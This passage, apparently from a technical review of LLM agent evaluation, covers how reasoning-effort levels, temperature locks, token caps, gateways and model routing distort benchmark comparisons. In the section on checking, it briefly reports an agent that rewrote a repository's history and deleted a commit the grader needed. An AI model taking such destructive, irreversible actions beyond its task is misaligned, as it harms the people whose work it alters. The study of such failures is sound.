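Repeated rollouts give stronger evidence. Sun and colleagues also analysed published results from DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 long software tasks that is separate from the model DeepSWE-preview. The results include four rollouts per task at each effort level. Between low and xhigh effort, pass@2 rose from 2.8% to 70.6% for GPT-5.6-luna, from 34.7% to 72.0% for GPT-5.6-terra, from 59.6% to 79.9% for GPT-5.6-sol, and from 43.8% to 64.2% for Claude Sonnet 5. These gains are too large to be run-to-run noise.

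Higher effort also costs more, even on tasks that don't need it. On the original SWE-Bench Pro tasks that GPT-5.6-sol solved at every effort level, the average cost rose from $0.27 at low to $1.24 at xhigh. The model wrote more per call and made more calls (28.4 on average, up from 14.7), and each call processes the whole conversation again.

On Terminal-Bench, every model failed some tasks at its highest effort level that it solved at its lowest. Chance alone would produce such reversals. If an agent has a 70% chance of solving a task at either level, it will solve it at the lower level and fail at the higher one 21% of the time. In the DeepSWE data, Sun and colleagues found reversals at rates comparable to chance, so they do not claim that higher effort made those tasks harder.

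### Gains that depend on the model and the task

Newer models can respond just as strongly. *CoworkerBench* (2026), which tests agents as coworkers in an organisation, reports that raising effort from low to the highest setting increased the pass rate by 26.3 points for Claude Opus 5.5 and 13.5 points for GPT-6.2 Astra. Across the models tested, higher effort multiplied reasoning tokens by up to 56.9 and turns by up to 3.8. The models whose reasoning grew most also gained most, so a small gain may mean that the effort setting barely changes how much a model reasons.

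The highest reasoning setting does not always produce the highest score. Weinberger and Hozez (2026), in *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents*, tested two models on 25 hard tasks from SWE-bench Verified, using Anthropic's Claude Code as the scaffold. Claude Sonnet 5 solved 12 tasks at low, 19 at high and 17 at xhigh, while Claude Opus 5 solved 17, 18 and 16. With so few tasks, each model's drop of two from high to xhigh is well within run-to-run noise. Sonnet 5's gain of seven from low to high is better evidence of a real effect, but Opus 5 may have gained nothing from more reasoning.

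In *ScrambleToolBench* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 55% of 20 five-task episodes at its lowest effort setting and 100% at its highest. Under a harder condition, the share rose from 10% to 90%. Its tokens per solved task barely changed, because extra reasoning reduced failed searches. For Claude Sonnet 5, low effort could be the most expensive setting per solved task. Extra reasoning can produce such savings when failures are common, but Sun and colleagues measured cost on tasks that every effort level solved.

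A benchmark that is too easy can hide any benefit from more reasoning. In *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), Claude Opus 5 got identical scores at all five effort levels on two tasks, but it already had full marks at the default level. *An Experimental Design Approach to Evaluating Agentic AI's Autonomous Model Discovery* (2026) analysed 140 agent runs at several effort levels and found that the effect on quality depended on the metric. The clearest effect was on the resources the agents used.

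### Thirty-six comparisons on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) reported a widely repeated finding in the opposite direction in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*. They collected 21,730 rollouts on nine benchmarks covering coding, web navigation, science and customer service. They ran four of the models at two reasoning settings each. OpenAI's o4-mini ran at low and high effort, and Claude Sonnet 3.7, Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.1 ran without reasoning and at "high".

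The abstract reports "higher reasoning effort reducing accuracy in the majority of runs", and Sun and colleagues repeat this. The body of the paper makes the weaker claim that accuracy was equal or lower in 21 of 36 comparisons. The scores in the appendix show that accuracy fell in 17 comparisons (slightly less than half), stayed the same in 4 and rose in 15.

If effort had no effect and each of the 32 changes were a coin flip, a split at least as uneven as 17 to 15 would occur 86% of the time. The sizes of the changes do not show general harm either. Accuracy rose by an average of 0.4 points across all 36 comparisons. On average, it rose by 4.1 points for o4-mini and fell by 1.4 points for the Claude models.

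Kapoor and colleagues ran most evaluations only once because repeats were too expensive. Their version of SWE-bench Verified had only 50 tasks, so each task was worth 2 points. All six score changes on it were between −4 and +4 points. The difference between two runs with identical settings could easily have a standard deviation of 6 or 7 points, so these six comparisons provide almost no evidence about the effect of reasoning effort.

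A few changes elsewhere are too large to dismiss as noise. On 307 competitive programming problems, o4-mini's score rose from 30.9% to 58.0%, and run noise in that difference has a standard deviation of at most 3.9 points. On 50 airline customer-service tasks, Claude Opus 4.1 fell from 54% to 32%, a drop more than twice the largest standard deviation that run noise could produce. The data suggest that more reasoning effort can help or hurt a lot in particular combinations of model, scaffold and task, but not that it usually hurts.

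"High" was also a modest setting for the Claude models, because LiteLLM, the software library Kapoor and colleagues used, translated it into a budget of 4,096 reasoning tokens. Their Claude results therefore compare no reasoning with a fairly small amount, on models from 2025, and may not apply to the highest reasoning levels of current models.

### What the overthinking study measured

Cuadron, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Danger of Overthinking*, tested 19 models on SWE-bench Verified with the OpenHands scaffold. They asked another language model to read the rollouts and grade each from 0 to 10 for overthinking, which they define as relying on internal reasoning instead of feedback from the environment. The judge did not know whether the agent had solved the task. It looked for three patterns:

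- **Analysis paralysis:** the agent keeps planning and makes little progress.
- **Rogue actions:** the agent issues several dependent commands at once without waiting to see whether the first one worked.
- **Premature disengagement:** the agent stops because it predicts an outcome that it has not tested.

Models with higher overthinking grades solved fewer issues, but this correlation between models does not show that reasoning caused the failures. Smaller models, for example, had higher grades and would probably have solved fewer issues anyway.

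Cuadron and colleagues varied reasoning effort for only one model, OpenAI's o1, which solved 29.1% of issues at high effort, for $1,400, and 21.0% at low effort, for $400. Their 3,908 graded rollouts average about 200 per model, but the benchmark has 500 tasks, so this gap is less certain than one from full runs would be.

The overthinking grade was also slightly lower at high effort (2.43) than at low effort (2.77). The paper describes the low-effort grade as 35% higher, but these figures give 14%. "Overthinking" in this study therefore does not mean using many reasoning tokens, and the study does not support setting effort to low.

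How o1 issued its commands affected its score more than reasoning effort did. At high effort, it solved 29.1% of issues without native function calling, a structured format for requesting actions, and 47.7% with it. Cuadron and colleagues doubt that function calling alone explains such a large gain, because it helped o1 much less on another benchmark.

Comparisons between models can give the opposite result from comparisons within a model. *CLASHarness* (2026) tested ten closed models as agents that operate a computer. Models that used more reasoning tokens tended to have lower pass rates, with a rank correlation of −0.70. But when the researchers raised each model's reasoning effort from low to high, five models improved significantly, four did not change and one got worse.

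### Better checking and exhausted limits

More reasoning can improve an agent's plan before it acts and lead it to check its work afterwards. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* says higher effort can help the model persist through the final checks on long tasks. Sun and colleagues counted the verification steps in their rollouts. On Terminal-Bench tasks that Claude Sonnet 5 solved at both its lowest and highest effort, the average rose from 6.6 steps at the lowest to 12.3 at the highest. On tasks it failed at both, the average rose from 4.3 to 5.5.

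Kapoor and colleagues found that agents that verified their answers were 13% to 87% more likely to succeed, depending on the benchmark. Some of that association may arise because an agent close to a solution has more to verify.

An agent can also check the wrong thing. On one Terminal-Bench task, GPT-5.6-sol at its highest effort reported that its answer met a numerical requirement, but the answer failed the grader's check of that requirement. The same model passed at low effort. On another task, GLM-5.2 had to remove secrets from a code repository. At maximum effort it did more checking but also rewrote the repository's history, which deleted a commit that the grader required. These examples of how extra work can fail are single rollouts, so they don't show how often it happens.

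Extra reasoning may also fail to improve scores. Weinberger and Hozez instructed agents to develop several approaches, compare them and implement the best. The instruction multiplied reasoning tokens by 2.4 to 7.4 on six open models, but the success rate was 95.2% with it and 96.5% without it. The tasks were so easy that they left little room for improvement.

Higher reasoning effort can lower a score most directly by making an agent reach a limit on the rollout. In CLASHarness, only Gemini 3.5 Flash got worse, with its pass rate falling from 13.5% at low effort to 3.0% at high effort. Its agents had 20 steps per attempt. At high effort, they spent many of those steps in repetitive reasoning loops and reached the limit in 91.9% of failed attempts. High effort therefore worked badly for this model with a 20-step limit, but a larger limit might have changed the result.

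Time limits can have the same effect. In Weinberger and Hozez's tests on SWE-bench Verified, every timeout and empty patch occurred at high or xhigh effort. Terminal-Bench also limits the time per task, and Sun and colleagues had to multiply those limits by 3 to 9 for four open models because of how their provider served them.

On SWE-Bench Pro, Sun and colleagues followed the benchmark's rule that a correct solution costing more than $5 counts as a failure. This rule suits measuring what an agent can do on a budget, but it can make a model seem less capable at higher reasoning effort.

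### How a token cap can cut off an action

The cap on output length causes a less visible problem, because it covers a model's reasoning and its next action together. Suppose an evaluator allows 8,000 tokens per response, and the agent needs 600 tokens to write a command that edits a file:

| Reasoning tokens needed | Tokens left for the command | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 6,000 | The command is complete |
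| 7,700 | 300 | The command breaks off halfway |
| 8,000 or more | 0 | There is no command |

In the last two cases, the model may have found the right edit but be unable to make it. For several models, Sun and colleagues used the text-based version of mini-SWE-agent, which requires exactly one complete command block per response, so a response cut off partway through the block counts as a format error.

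Even a low rate of such cuts can affect many tasks. If 1% of responses reach the cap and a rollout has 31 responses, about the average in the experiments by Bjarnason and colleagues, 27% of rollouts will contain at least one cut. Many agents will recover on the next turn, but higher effort makes cuts more frequent, so more rollouts may fail because of them. An evaluator who kept the same cap at every effort level could mistake these failures for a harmful effect of reasoning.

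Providers report why each response ended, so evaluators can count how many reached the token cap. If the number isn't negligible, they can raise the cap and rerun the affected rollouts. Sun and colleagues set the cap at 32,000 tokens per call on SWE-Bench Pro and 128,000 on their mathematics and science questions.

### Why "medium" is not a common unit

The same effort label can mean different amounts of reasoning on different models, because each provider creates its levels in its own way. Sun and colleagues describe several methods:

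- OpenAI trained its open-weight gpt-oss models to follow an effort keyword in the prompt.
- DeepSeek-V4 learned from specialist models that its developers had trained with different penalties for length.
- The developers of Kimi K3 penalised attempts that exceeded a token budget, which included the text of tool calls.
- Inkling learned to respond to a continuous effort value, combined with a cost for every token.

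Models also differ in which reasoning levels they offer. GLM-5.2 has only "high" and "max" when it reasons, so nobody can compare it with another model at medium. Even identical token counts would not make two models equivalent, because one may use its tokens more efficiently. *Exstill* (Wei et al., 2026) cites a report from Anthropic that Claude Opus 4.5 at medium effort matched Claude Sonnet 4.5's best SWE-bench Verified score with 76% fewer output tokens.

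Raising a single model's reasoning level does not always raise its score either. On Terminal-Bench, Claude Sonnet 5 solved 75.3% of tasks with reasoning turned off and only 57.3% at low effort. Inkling also did best with reasoning off. Agents can partly compensate for the lack of separate reasoning by taking more steps. On tasks that GPT-5.6-luna solved at every level, it averaged 21.5 calls with reasoning off and 5.4 at low effort, and it cost 4.6 times as much with reasoning off.

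Models can also run at different effort levels when an evaluator leaves effort unspecified, because their defaults differ. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, the default is medium for Claude Opus 5.5 and high for Claude Fable 5.2, so the same request runs one level higher on Fable 5.2. The difference produces no error and shows up only as changes in cost, speed and results.

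The Terminal-Bench scores from Sun and colleagues show how mismatched levels could reverse a ranking:

| Setting | GPT-5.6-terra | Claude Sonnet 5 | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both at medium | 68.5% | 64.0% | terra by 4.5 points |
| Both at high | 74.2% | 70.8% | terra by 3.4 points |
| terra at medium, Sonnet 5 at high | 68.5% | 70.8% | Sonnet 5 by 2.3 points |

If these two models had the same defaults as Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, an evaluator who omitted the setting would get the results in the last row. The gaps are small enough to be random variation between runs, but repeating the runs would not remove the error, because the mismatch in settings favours the same model every time.

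Omitting the effort setting can also produce different results from choosing any obvious level. In *The Price of Thinking*, Moon (2026) sent 30 competition mathematics problems to Claude Sonnet 5, five times each with effort set to high and five times each with effort omitted. Calls with effort set to high cost about one cent more (interval 0.2 to 2.0 cents). The experiment did not involve agents, which make many calls and could multiply such a difference.

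A scaffold can set its own default reasoning effort. Weinberger and Hozez found that DeepSeek Harness, a scaffold for coding agents, turned on heavy reasoning for every ordinary request. With Claude Sonnet 5 on five easy tasks, controlling the effort cut the cost by 75% in DeepSeek Harness and by about 19% in Claude Code. The agents in DeepSeek Harness solved every task either way. Evaluators therefore need to check the effort level that the scaffold sends to the provider, as well as the provider's documentation.

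### Effort and run-to-run variance

There is little evidence on whether reasoning effort changes the spread of scores between identical runs. Sun and colleagues ran their own agent tasks once per effort level, so their results cannot separate a change in spread from a change in the average.

The DeepSWE results limit how noisy a low-scoring agent's score can be. If p is the agent's chance of solving a given task in one run, the gap between pass@2 and pass@1 equals the mean of p(1 − p), which cannot be larger than pass@1 itself. GPT-5.6-luna's pass@2 at low effort is 2.8%, so its mean p(1 − p) is at most 0.014, and the run-to-run standard deviation of its score on the 113 tasks is at most 1.1 points. An agent that solves about half of those tasks could have a standard deviation of up to 4.7 points. Raising effort can therefore make scores noisier for an agent that fails almost every task and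 steadier for one that already solves most of them.

Between these extremes, the theory does not predict whether more reasoning raises or lowers the standard deviation across rollouts. An agent might start to reliably solve tasks it used to solve only sometimes, which would lower it, or occasionally solve tasks it used to fail reliably, which would raise it. A standard deviation measured at one effort level may therefore be wrong at another, so an evaluator who compares two levels needs repeated rollouts at both.

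## Which models let users set the temperature

To test a commercial model at several temperatures, an evaluator sends the chosen value to the provider with each request. Some providers apply the value, some reject the request with an error (usually status code 400, which means the request is invalid), and others accept the request but ignore the value. The evaluator can tell from an error that the setting is unavailable, but can't tell from the responses when a provider has ignored the value.

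In early December 2026 the rules for the main model families were:

| Models | Release or rule change | Custom temperature |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o-series and GPT-5 | From September 2024 | Error |
| OpenAI GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 | Late 2025 | Honoured at effort "none", error at any other level |
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 | November 2026 | Unsupported, and OpenAI tells developers to omit it |
| Claude models up to Sonnet 4.6 | Before April 2026 | Honoured when extended thinking is off |
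| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | Error for any non-default value |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | Error, probably for any non-default value |
| First Gemini 3 models | Late 2025 | Honoured, but Google advises against changing it |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite | July 2026 | Ignored |
| Gemini 4 | October and November 2026 | Google tells developers to remove it |
| Open-weight models on the user's own machines | Any | Honoured |

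### OpenAI

OpenAI fixed temperature and top-p at 1 when it released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024. The later o-series models and the original GPT-5 models return an error if a request contains a temperature.

According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.2*, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 are exceptions that accept a temperature, a top-p value and a request for log-probabilities (the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to its tokens), but only at reasoning effort "none". Because "none" is the default on GPT-5.2, a request that doesn't specify effort can run at temperature 0, but the same request fails if the evaluator raises the effort to "low". A GPT-5.2 score at temperature 0 is therefore a score without reasoning, and outside researchers can't vary the model's temperature while it reasons.

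OpenAI suggests using the settings for effort, verbosity and output length instead. These change how much the model writes, but they don't directly control how randomly it picks each token.

GPT-6.2 removes the exception. OpenAI's guide lists temperature, top-p and log-probabilities as unsupported, and OpenAI tells developers to omit them and to replace effort "none" or "minimal" with "low". The guide doesn't specify whether a request that includes the unsupported parameters fails. In either case, evaluators have no documented way to change the temperature.

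### Anthropic

Starting with Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic returns an error for any request that sets temperature, top-p or top-k to anything except the default. The model came out on 16 April 2026, according to Kim in *Claude Opus 4.7*. In a forum post, *Anyone else hit breaking changes migrating from Opus 4.6 to 4.7?*, a developer cites Anthropic's migration guide for the same rule, complains that the change took effect on the day of release, and asks what can replace temperature 0 for people who need nearly repeatable output.

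For Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic tells developers to omit all three parameters and warns that some values return an error. The restriction carries over from Claude Opus 5, according to the guide, so the values that fail are most likely still the non-default ones. If so, an evaluator could explicitly send the default values without getting an error, but doing so would have no effect.

Turning reasoning off let users set the temperature on GPT-5.2, but it does not seem to do so on Claude Opus 5. Opus 5 lets users disable thinking at effort levels up to "high", but Anthropic's guide mentions no exception to the sampling restriction for that case. On Fable 5.2, thinking is always on, and a request to disable it returns an error.

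### Google

Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* strongly recommends leaving the temperature at its default of 1.0, and warns that lower values may cause looping or worse performance, especially on complex maths or reasoning tasks. The warning implies that these models do apply the temperature users set.

On 21 July 2026, Google deprecated temperature, top-p and top-k, meaning it no longer recommends them and may remove them. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* for the same day, two new models, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, ignore custom values of all three. The same models return an error for custom frequency and presence penalties, which discourage repetition. An evaluator who sends a temperature and gets no error therefore can't conclude that the setting took effect, even if the model rejects other unsupported settings.

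It is less clear whether users can set the temperature on Gemini 4. Google released Gemini 4 Argon on 13 October 2026, and Google Cloud lists general availability dates between 10 and 18 November for Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon. In its migration guide, Google Cloud tells developers to remove temperature, top-p and top-k from requests to all four models. The guide says that using the old token budget for reasoning returns an error on Gemini 4, but it doesn't say the same about temperature.

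Google's own guidance does not establish whether Gemini 4 rejects a temperature value or ignores it, and secondary sources conflict. Schmalbach, a software developer, reports that Google announced in its guide to Gemini 3.6 Flash that future model generations would return errors for these parameters. Neon, a company whose gateway passes requests to various models, lists temperature as supported on Gemini 4 Argon through one of its two routes but not the other. That could mean only that the request succeeds, even if the model ignores the value. Google's guidance is still reason enough not to rely on the setting.

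An evaluator can check whether the temperature setting works by sending an open-ended prompt, such as a request for a random animal, 50 times at temperature 0 and 50 times at 1. If the setting works, the answers at 0 should be far less varied. If the two sets vary about equally over several such prompts, the service probably isn't applying the value.

### The reasons providers give

Google Cloud explains the deprecation by saying that the model "manages its own sampling for optimal results". The earlier warning about loops is consistent with the experiments on open reasoning models, which repeated themselves more often at low temperatures. That is a reason to discourage temperature 0, but it doesn't explain why users shouldn't be able to choose 0.9 or a different top-p.

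Anthropic's reason is available only second-hand, from AI Beat (2026), which reports that the company considers these parameters a poor way to control a model's output and prompting a more reliable one. Google similarly recommends that users who want more deterministic output write a system instruction with explicit rules. An instruction can make one answer much more probable, which may be enough for an application. In an experiment, it is a poor replacement for a temperature setting because it changes the token scores, so it may change the model's behaviour as well as its randomness.

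OpenAI's guides to GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2 give no reason. Several explanations are plausible for all three companies, but they are conjecture. Reinforcement learning may have tuned the models to one temperature, so that other values would make them look worse than they are. A fixed temperature also leaves fewer configurations to test and support. Log-probabilities could help a competitor train a copy, since they reveal more about the model than the chosen token does. Anthropic protects Fable 5.2's reasoning by making its thinking blocks work only in the account that produced them or a linked account, but its guide does not connect this to temperature.

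### Open-weight models

Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own machines can choose any temperature, because their software divides the token scores by the temperature. This includes reasoning models from companies that also sell commercial models, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss and Google's Gemma 4. Researchers have run Gemma 4 agents at temperature 1.5. The temperature lock on a commercial model is therefore a restriction of the service, not a technical necessity.

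Developers of open-weight models usually publish a recommended temperature, as they did for the three models in the repeated-run experiments. Users can set a different temperature, which may make the answers better or worse. They can also change the other decoding settings and record the token scores. Users who rent the same model from a hosting company lose some of this control, because the company chooses the hardware and server software.

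### A catalogue of 205 models

The widest survey of which models accept a temperature setting is a by-product of a study on another subject. In *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, Dai and Fan (2026) asked models to count the letters in a row of identical letters. They requested temperature 0 for every model, to get greedy decoding, and recorded the exceptions. The paper was first published in May 2026, and a later revision includes models released as late as August.

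Of the 205 models, 33 offered no temperature control. Twenty-seven of these were from OpenAI's o-series and GPT-5 family, five were Claude models from Opus 4.7 onward, and one was a Google model. Another 25 did not accept a seed. These 33 are 16% of the catalogue, which includes many older and smaller models, but Dai and Fan note that leaving out OpenAI's reasoning models would have removed much of the frontier.

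Two entries seem inconsistent with the providers' own pages. Dai and Fan class GPT-5.2 as always rejecting a temperature setting, but OpenAI allows one at effort "none". A single label per model is therefore too coarse, because a model can be locked at one reasoning level and open at another. Dai and Fan also list Claude Opus 5 as ignoring the value, while Anthropic describes its restriction as the same one that produces errors on Fable 5.2. This difference does not affect the total, because both behaviours count as locked.

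Dai and Fan also measured how much results vary when nobody can set the temperature. For each model they estimated a counting capacity, the length up to which it gives the exact count more often than not. They then rescanned the lengths around that boundary five times for nine locked models and for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which honours temperature 0. These are five of the ten:

| Model | Temperature 0 | Boundary in five scans | Standard deviation, as a share of the original capacity |
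|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Rejects | 103, 103, 102, 102, 101 | 0.7% |
| GPT-5 | Rejects | 101, 102, 103, 103, 101 | 0.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Ignores | 162, 162, 159, 179, 161 | 4.1% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | Rejects | 106, 106, 96, 114, 108 | 6.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Honours | 370, 424, 407, 370, 370 | 7.2% |

The model at temperature 0 had the largest spread of the ten. Its five scans were no more likely to agree on whether a particular length came out right or wrong than independent draws would have been. Coding agents' runs also differed under greedy decoding. But only one model served as a temperature 0 control, and five scans give a poor estimate of a standard deviation, so the true value could be 40% lower than the estimate or almost three times as high. The comparison does not show that locked models are generally steadier.

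These rescans also understate the spread, because most started at 80% of the original capacity and could not detect a boundary below that. In five later scans that started at much shorter lengths, the boundary for Gemini 3.7 Flash ranged from 290 to 394, with a standard deviation of 12% of the average. Dai and Fan therefore do not interpret differences of 20% to 30% between single scans of two models.

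Each question called for one number and the models used no tools, so these tests did not involve agent work. The boundary also summarises replies at many lengths. For both reasons, a 5% spread in counting capacity can't be converted into points on SWE-bench Verified.

### What a temperature of 1 leaves unknown

Even if a provider documents a fixed temperature of 1, an outsider does not know how the model draws its tokens, because the provider may not disclose the truncation rule. With the three-token vocabulary from earlier (scores 2, 1 and 0), temperature 1 gives probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 without truncation. Adding top-p at 0.9 while keeping the temperature at 1 changes them to 0.73, 0.27 and 0, so the model can no longer produce the third token.

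Two models that both run at temperature 1 can also differ greatly in how varied their output is, because training can make a model's token scores more or less spread out. The softmax formula depends only on the ratio z_i/T, so a model with scores 4, 2 and 0 at temperature 2 has exactly the same probabilities as one with scores 2, 1 and 0 at temperature 1.

Log-probabilities would allow users to partly check which temperature a service uses. Suppose the service reports probabilities of 0.67 and 0.24 for two tokens, calculated before it applies the temperature. If the tokens appear in about 67 and 24 of every 100 samples, the temperature is 1. Frequencies near 87 and 12 would indicate a temperature of 0.5. Without the reported probabilities, users can infer only the ratio of each token's score to the temperature (z_i/T), not the temperature itself. Hidden reasoning makes even the frequencies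 hard to interpret, because the model writes a different chain of reasoning before each answer, and each chain changes the scores.

A provider could also change the settings during a response, for example by using one temperature for reasoning and another for commands, or by raising the temperature when the model begins to repeat itself. Google says Gemini manages its own sampling, which could include such changes, but that is speculation.

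Services may also change what the model sees. If a scaffold edits earlier parts of a conversation, for example to shorten old command output, GPT-6.2's main interface drops the model's earlier reasoning. OpenAI warns that this can lower answer quality and make the model use tokens repeating work. By default, Claude Fable 5.2 returns an error if a request includes the model's earlier reasoning after such an edit. Two scaffolds with identical settings can therefore give the same model different amounts of its past reasoning.

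Providers sometimes route a request to a different model from the one named. Since 8 October 2026, Google has sent Gemini API requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash, and requests for Gemini 3.5 Flash to Gemini 3.6 Flash. Google's release notes say that 3.6 Flash ignores the temperature setting and describe this as a change from earlier Flash models, so 3.5 Flash presumably applied it. A script that ran 3.5 Flash at temperature 0 would have kept working after that date, but with another model and at another temperature. Google deprecated Gemini 4 Argon on 1 December, seven weeks after its release, and announced automatic routing for it too, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*.

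Anthropic documents these substitutions as an option users must turn on. When safety filters block a request to Fable 5.2, Anthropic's service can retry it on another model, such as Claude Opus 4.8 or Opus 5, which does not receive Fable's earlier reasoning. If an evaluator enables this option during a benchmark, the score may partly reflect a second model's answers.

### When a gateway drops the setting

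Many evaluators access models through a gateway, a service that offers one interface to many providers and translates each request into the provider's format. If a provider doesn't support a setting, the gateway can pass it on and let the request fail, or remove it before sending the request.

OpenRouter, a widely used gateway, removes the temperature setting from requests to Claude Opus 4.7. According to its documentation, temperature, top-p and top-k have no effect on this model, but requests containing them still succeed. If a research team compared ten models through OpenRouter with the temperature set to 0 in a shared configuration file, Opus 4.7 would run at Anthropic's own settings, but the team's request logs would show a temperature of 0 for all ten. The team would then unknowingly report that every model used greedy decoding when Opus 4.7 had not. If the team had called Anthropic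 directly, the first request would have failed and revealed the problem.

Services can also ignore a reasoning effort setting. OpenRouter ignored its general effort setting on Claude 4.6 and newer models until 22 June 2026, although a separate "verbosity" setting did control Anthropic's effort level. A team that compared "low" with "high" through the general setting before that date could have run the same effort level twice and concluded that effort made no difference.

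The most extreme case comes from Dai and Fan, who used counting errors as a fingerprint to identify which models a reseller was serving. Eight of the Claude names it advertised gave almost the same answers, with a counting capacity of 460 to 480, whereas the real models range from 92 to 622. The GPT and Grok names they tested all led to a single small OpenAI model. The operator later confirmed both findings. A comparison of models through this reseller would mostly have tested the same two systems under different names.

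A gateway's success message is weak evidence that a setting reached the model. Dai and Fan label each affected model in their data "temperature-locked" so that later users can exclude its results. A paper can also identify these models by listing the temperature it requested beside the one the provider's documentation allows.

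## How leaderboards and papers set decoding when models differ

A comparison of twenty current models will usually include some that accept a temperature and some that do not. Evaluators cannot remove this difference, so every leaderboard and paper needs a rule for handling it. Most published rules follow one of four policies:

- Send temperature 0 to every model that accepts it.
- Send one moderate value, such as 0.7, to every model that accepts it.
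- Use the value that each model's developer recommends.
- Send no temperature, so that every model runs at its default.

A temperature-locked model runs at its provider's setting under all four policies, so the choice of policy changes only the other models' scores. This can move those models up or down relative to the locked ones.

### Temperature 0 wherever a model accepts it

The best-known example of this policy was the leaderboard that compares models on SWE-bench Verified with mini-SWE-agent. In October 2025, its maintainers set the temperature to 0.0 "if the temperature parameter is supported". They wanted an "apples-to-apples comparison" of models, so they also gave every model the same plain scaffold.

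The SWE-bench maintainers dropped the rule with version 2 of mini-SWE-agent, and they send no temperature for results from release 2.x onward. They warn that results from 1.x and 2.x are not necessarily comparable. The reason they give is that models now request commands through tool calling, whereas the older scaffold extracted commands from the model's text. If a model scores higher under 2.x, the leaderboard alone can't show whether the new command format or the change in temperature setting was responsible.

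Papers often give a different reason for temperature 0. *SWE-Doctor* (2026), which introduces a coding agent that diagnoses bugs by running tests that reproduce them, used it for Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiMo-V2.5-Pro "to reduce randomness". GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini ran at their default temperature because OpenAI offers no temperature control for them. The paper cites earlier work for both choices, so they may be spreading partly by convention. However, temperature 0 did not make scores more stable in repeated runs of coding agents, where scores varied at least as much as at the recommended temperatures.

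The policy lowers the scores of models that do worse with greedy decoding, but it doesn't affect locked models. In the experiments on coding agents, the effect of temperature 0 ranged from none to a loss of 15 points, and no model clearly gained, so the policy probably favours locked models on average. This bias doesn't cancel out over a large leaderboard, because the locked models are mostly the newest commercial ones, and open-weight models are never locked when evaluators run them on their own machines. Part of any measured lead of closed models over open ones could therefore come from the temperature.

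*SWE-Doctor* is less exposed to this bias because it mainly compares three agents that use the same model. Averaged over the five models, its own agent solved 75.7% of SWE-bench Verified and mini-SWE-agent solved 73.7%. But readers might also use the results to rank the models. With mini-SWE-agent, GPT-5.4 solved 76.8% at its default temperature and MiMo-V2.5-Pro solved 75.5% at temperature 0. That 1.3-point lead could easily come from run noise or the temperature difference.

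### One moderate value wherever a model accepts it

In *Failing to Explore*, JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested how well models search with a limited number of tries, for instance when looking for the highest point of a hidden curve. To keep decoding settings identical wherever they could, they set temperature to 0.7 and top-p to 0.95 for all models with these controls. The GPT-5 models ran at the provider's default temperature of 1.

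A temperature of 0.7 is closer than 0 to the locked models' setting, and it makes repetition loops less likely than greedy decoding. However, it may not suit a given model. It is well above the 0.2 that Mistral recommends for Devstral-2 and well below the 1.0 recommended for DeepSWE-preview.

The mismatch is a problem here because the researchers wanted to measure exploration, and a more random model might try more distant points. Their main conclusion is still fairly safe, because models at both temperatures fell well short of a simple search program. With 48 tries on the hidden curve, Qwen3-8B reached 59% of the maximum on average and GPT-5 reached 72%, while the program reached 97%. The ranking of Qwen3-8B and GPT-5 is less certain. JafariRaviz and colleagues ran each model 40 to 100 times per task, which makes the averages precise but doesn't remove any bias from the unequal temperatures.

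A variant of this policy sets a temperature only for models that do not reason. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, tested 14 models as agents that look for formulas in scientific data. They sent no temperature to the 13 reasoning models, because several providers reject the setting, and used 0.4 for GPT-4o-mini. They do not explain why they chose 0.4.

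Huang and colleagues ran all 13 reasoning models at medium effort to compare the models' abilities rather than how much computation each provider spends by default. This only partly achieves the aim, because medium effort is not the same amount of computation for every model, but it avoids comparing one model at low effort with another at high effort. They also allowed reasoning models 65,536 output tokens per response, because smaller caps had cut off code in the middle of an expression. GPT-4o-mini had a cap of 8,192 tokens.

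GPT-4o-mini came last on all three of the benchmark's measures, by 17 points on one of them. It differed from the other models in temperature, token cap and reasoning, and it is also much older, so we can't tell from its low scores what effect temperature had.

### The value each developer recommends

SWE-rebench, a benchmark that regularly adds new GitHub issues to limit the chance that models saw them in training, uses the generation settings that each model's developer recommends. Its maintainers accept that tuning the settings for a particular model could raise its score, but they prefer a reliable baseline with the same scaffold and prompts for every model. They run each model five times on the full benchmark and publish the average score, the standard error and pass@5. They warn that reporting only the best run can overstate what a model can do.

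Running each model at its developer's recommended settings would let DeepSWE-preview use the temperature where it works well. The resulting score would be close to what a careful user would get, but it would depend on the developer's recommendation as well as the model. Developers differ in how thoroughly they tune these settings, and a value chosen for conversation may work poorly for a coding agent. This policy therefore favours developers who have tuned their recommendations on tasks similar to the benchmark's.

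Developers may also recommend a range instead of a single value, or nothing at all. Sun, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation is All You Need*, followed the official recommendations for 20 small and mid-sized reasoning models. For QwQ-32B, the recommended top-k was between 20 and 40 and the recommended presence penalty was between 0 and 2, so they picked 30 and 1. If a developer recommended nothing, they used the values for the model it was built from or, if that had none, the defaults of their server software. Two evaluators could both follow the recommendations and still use different settings.

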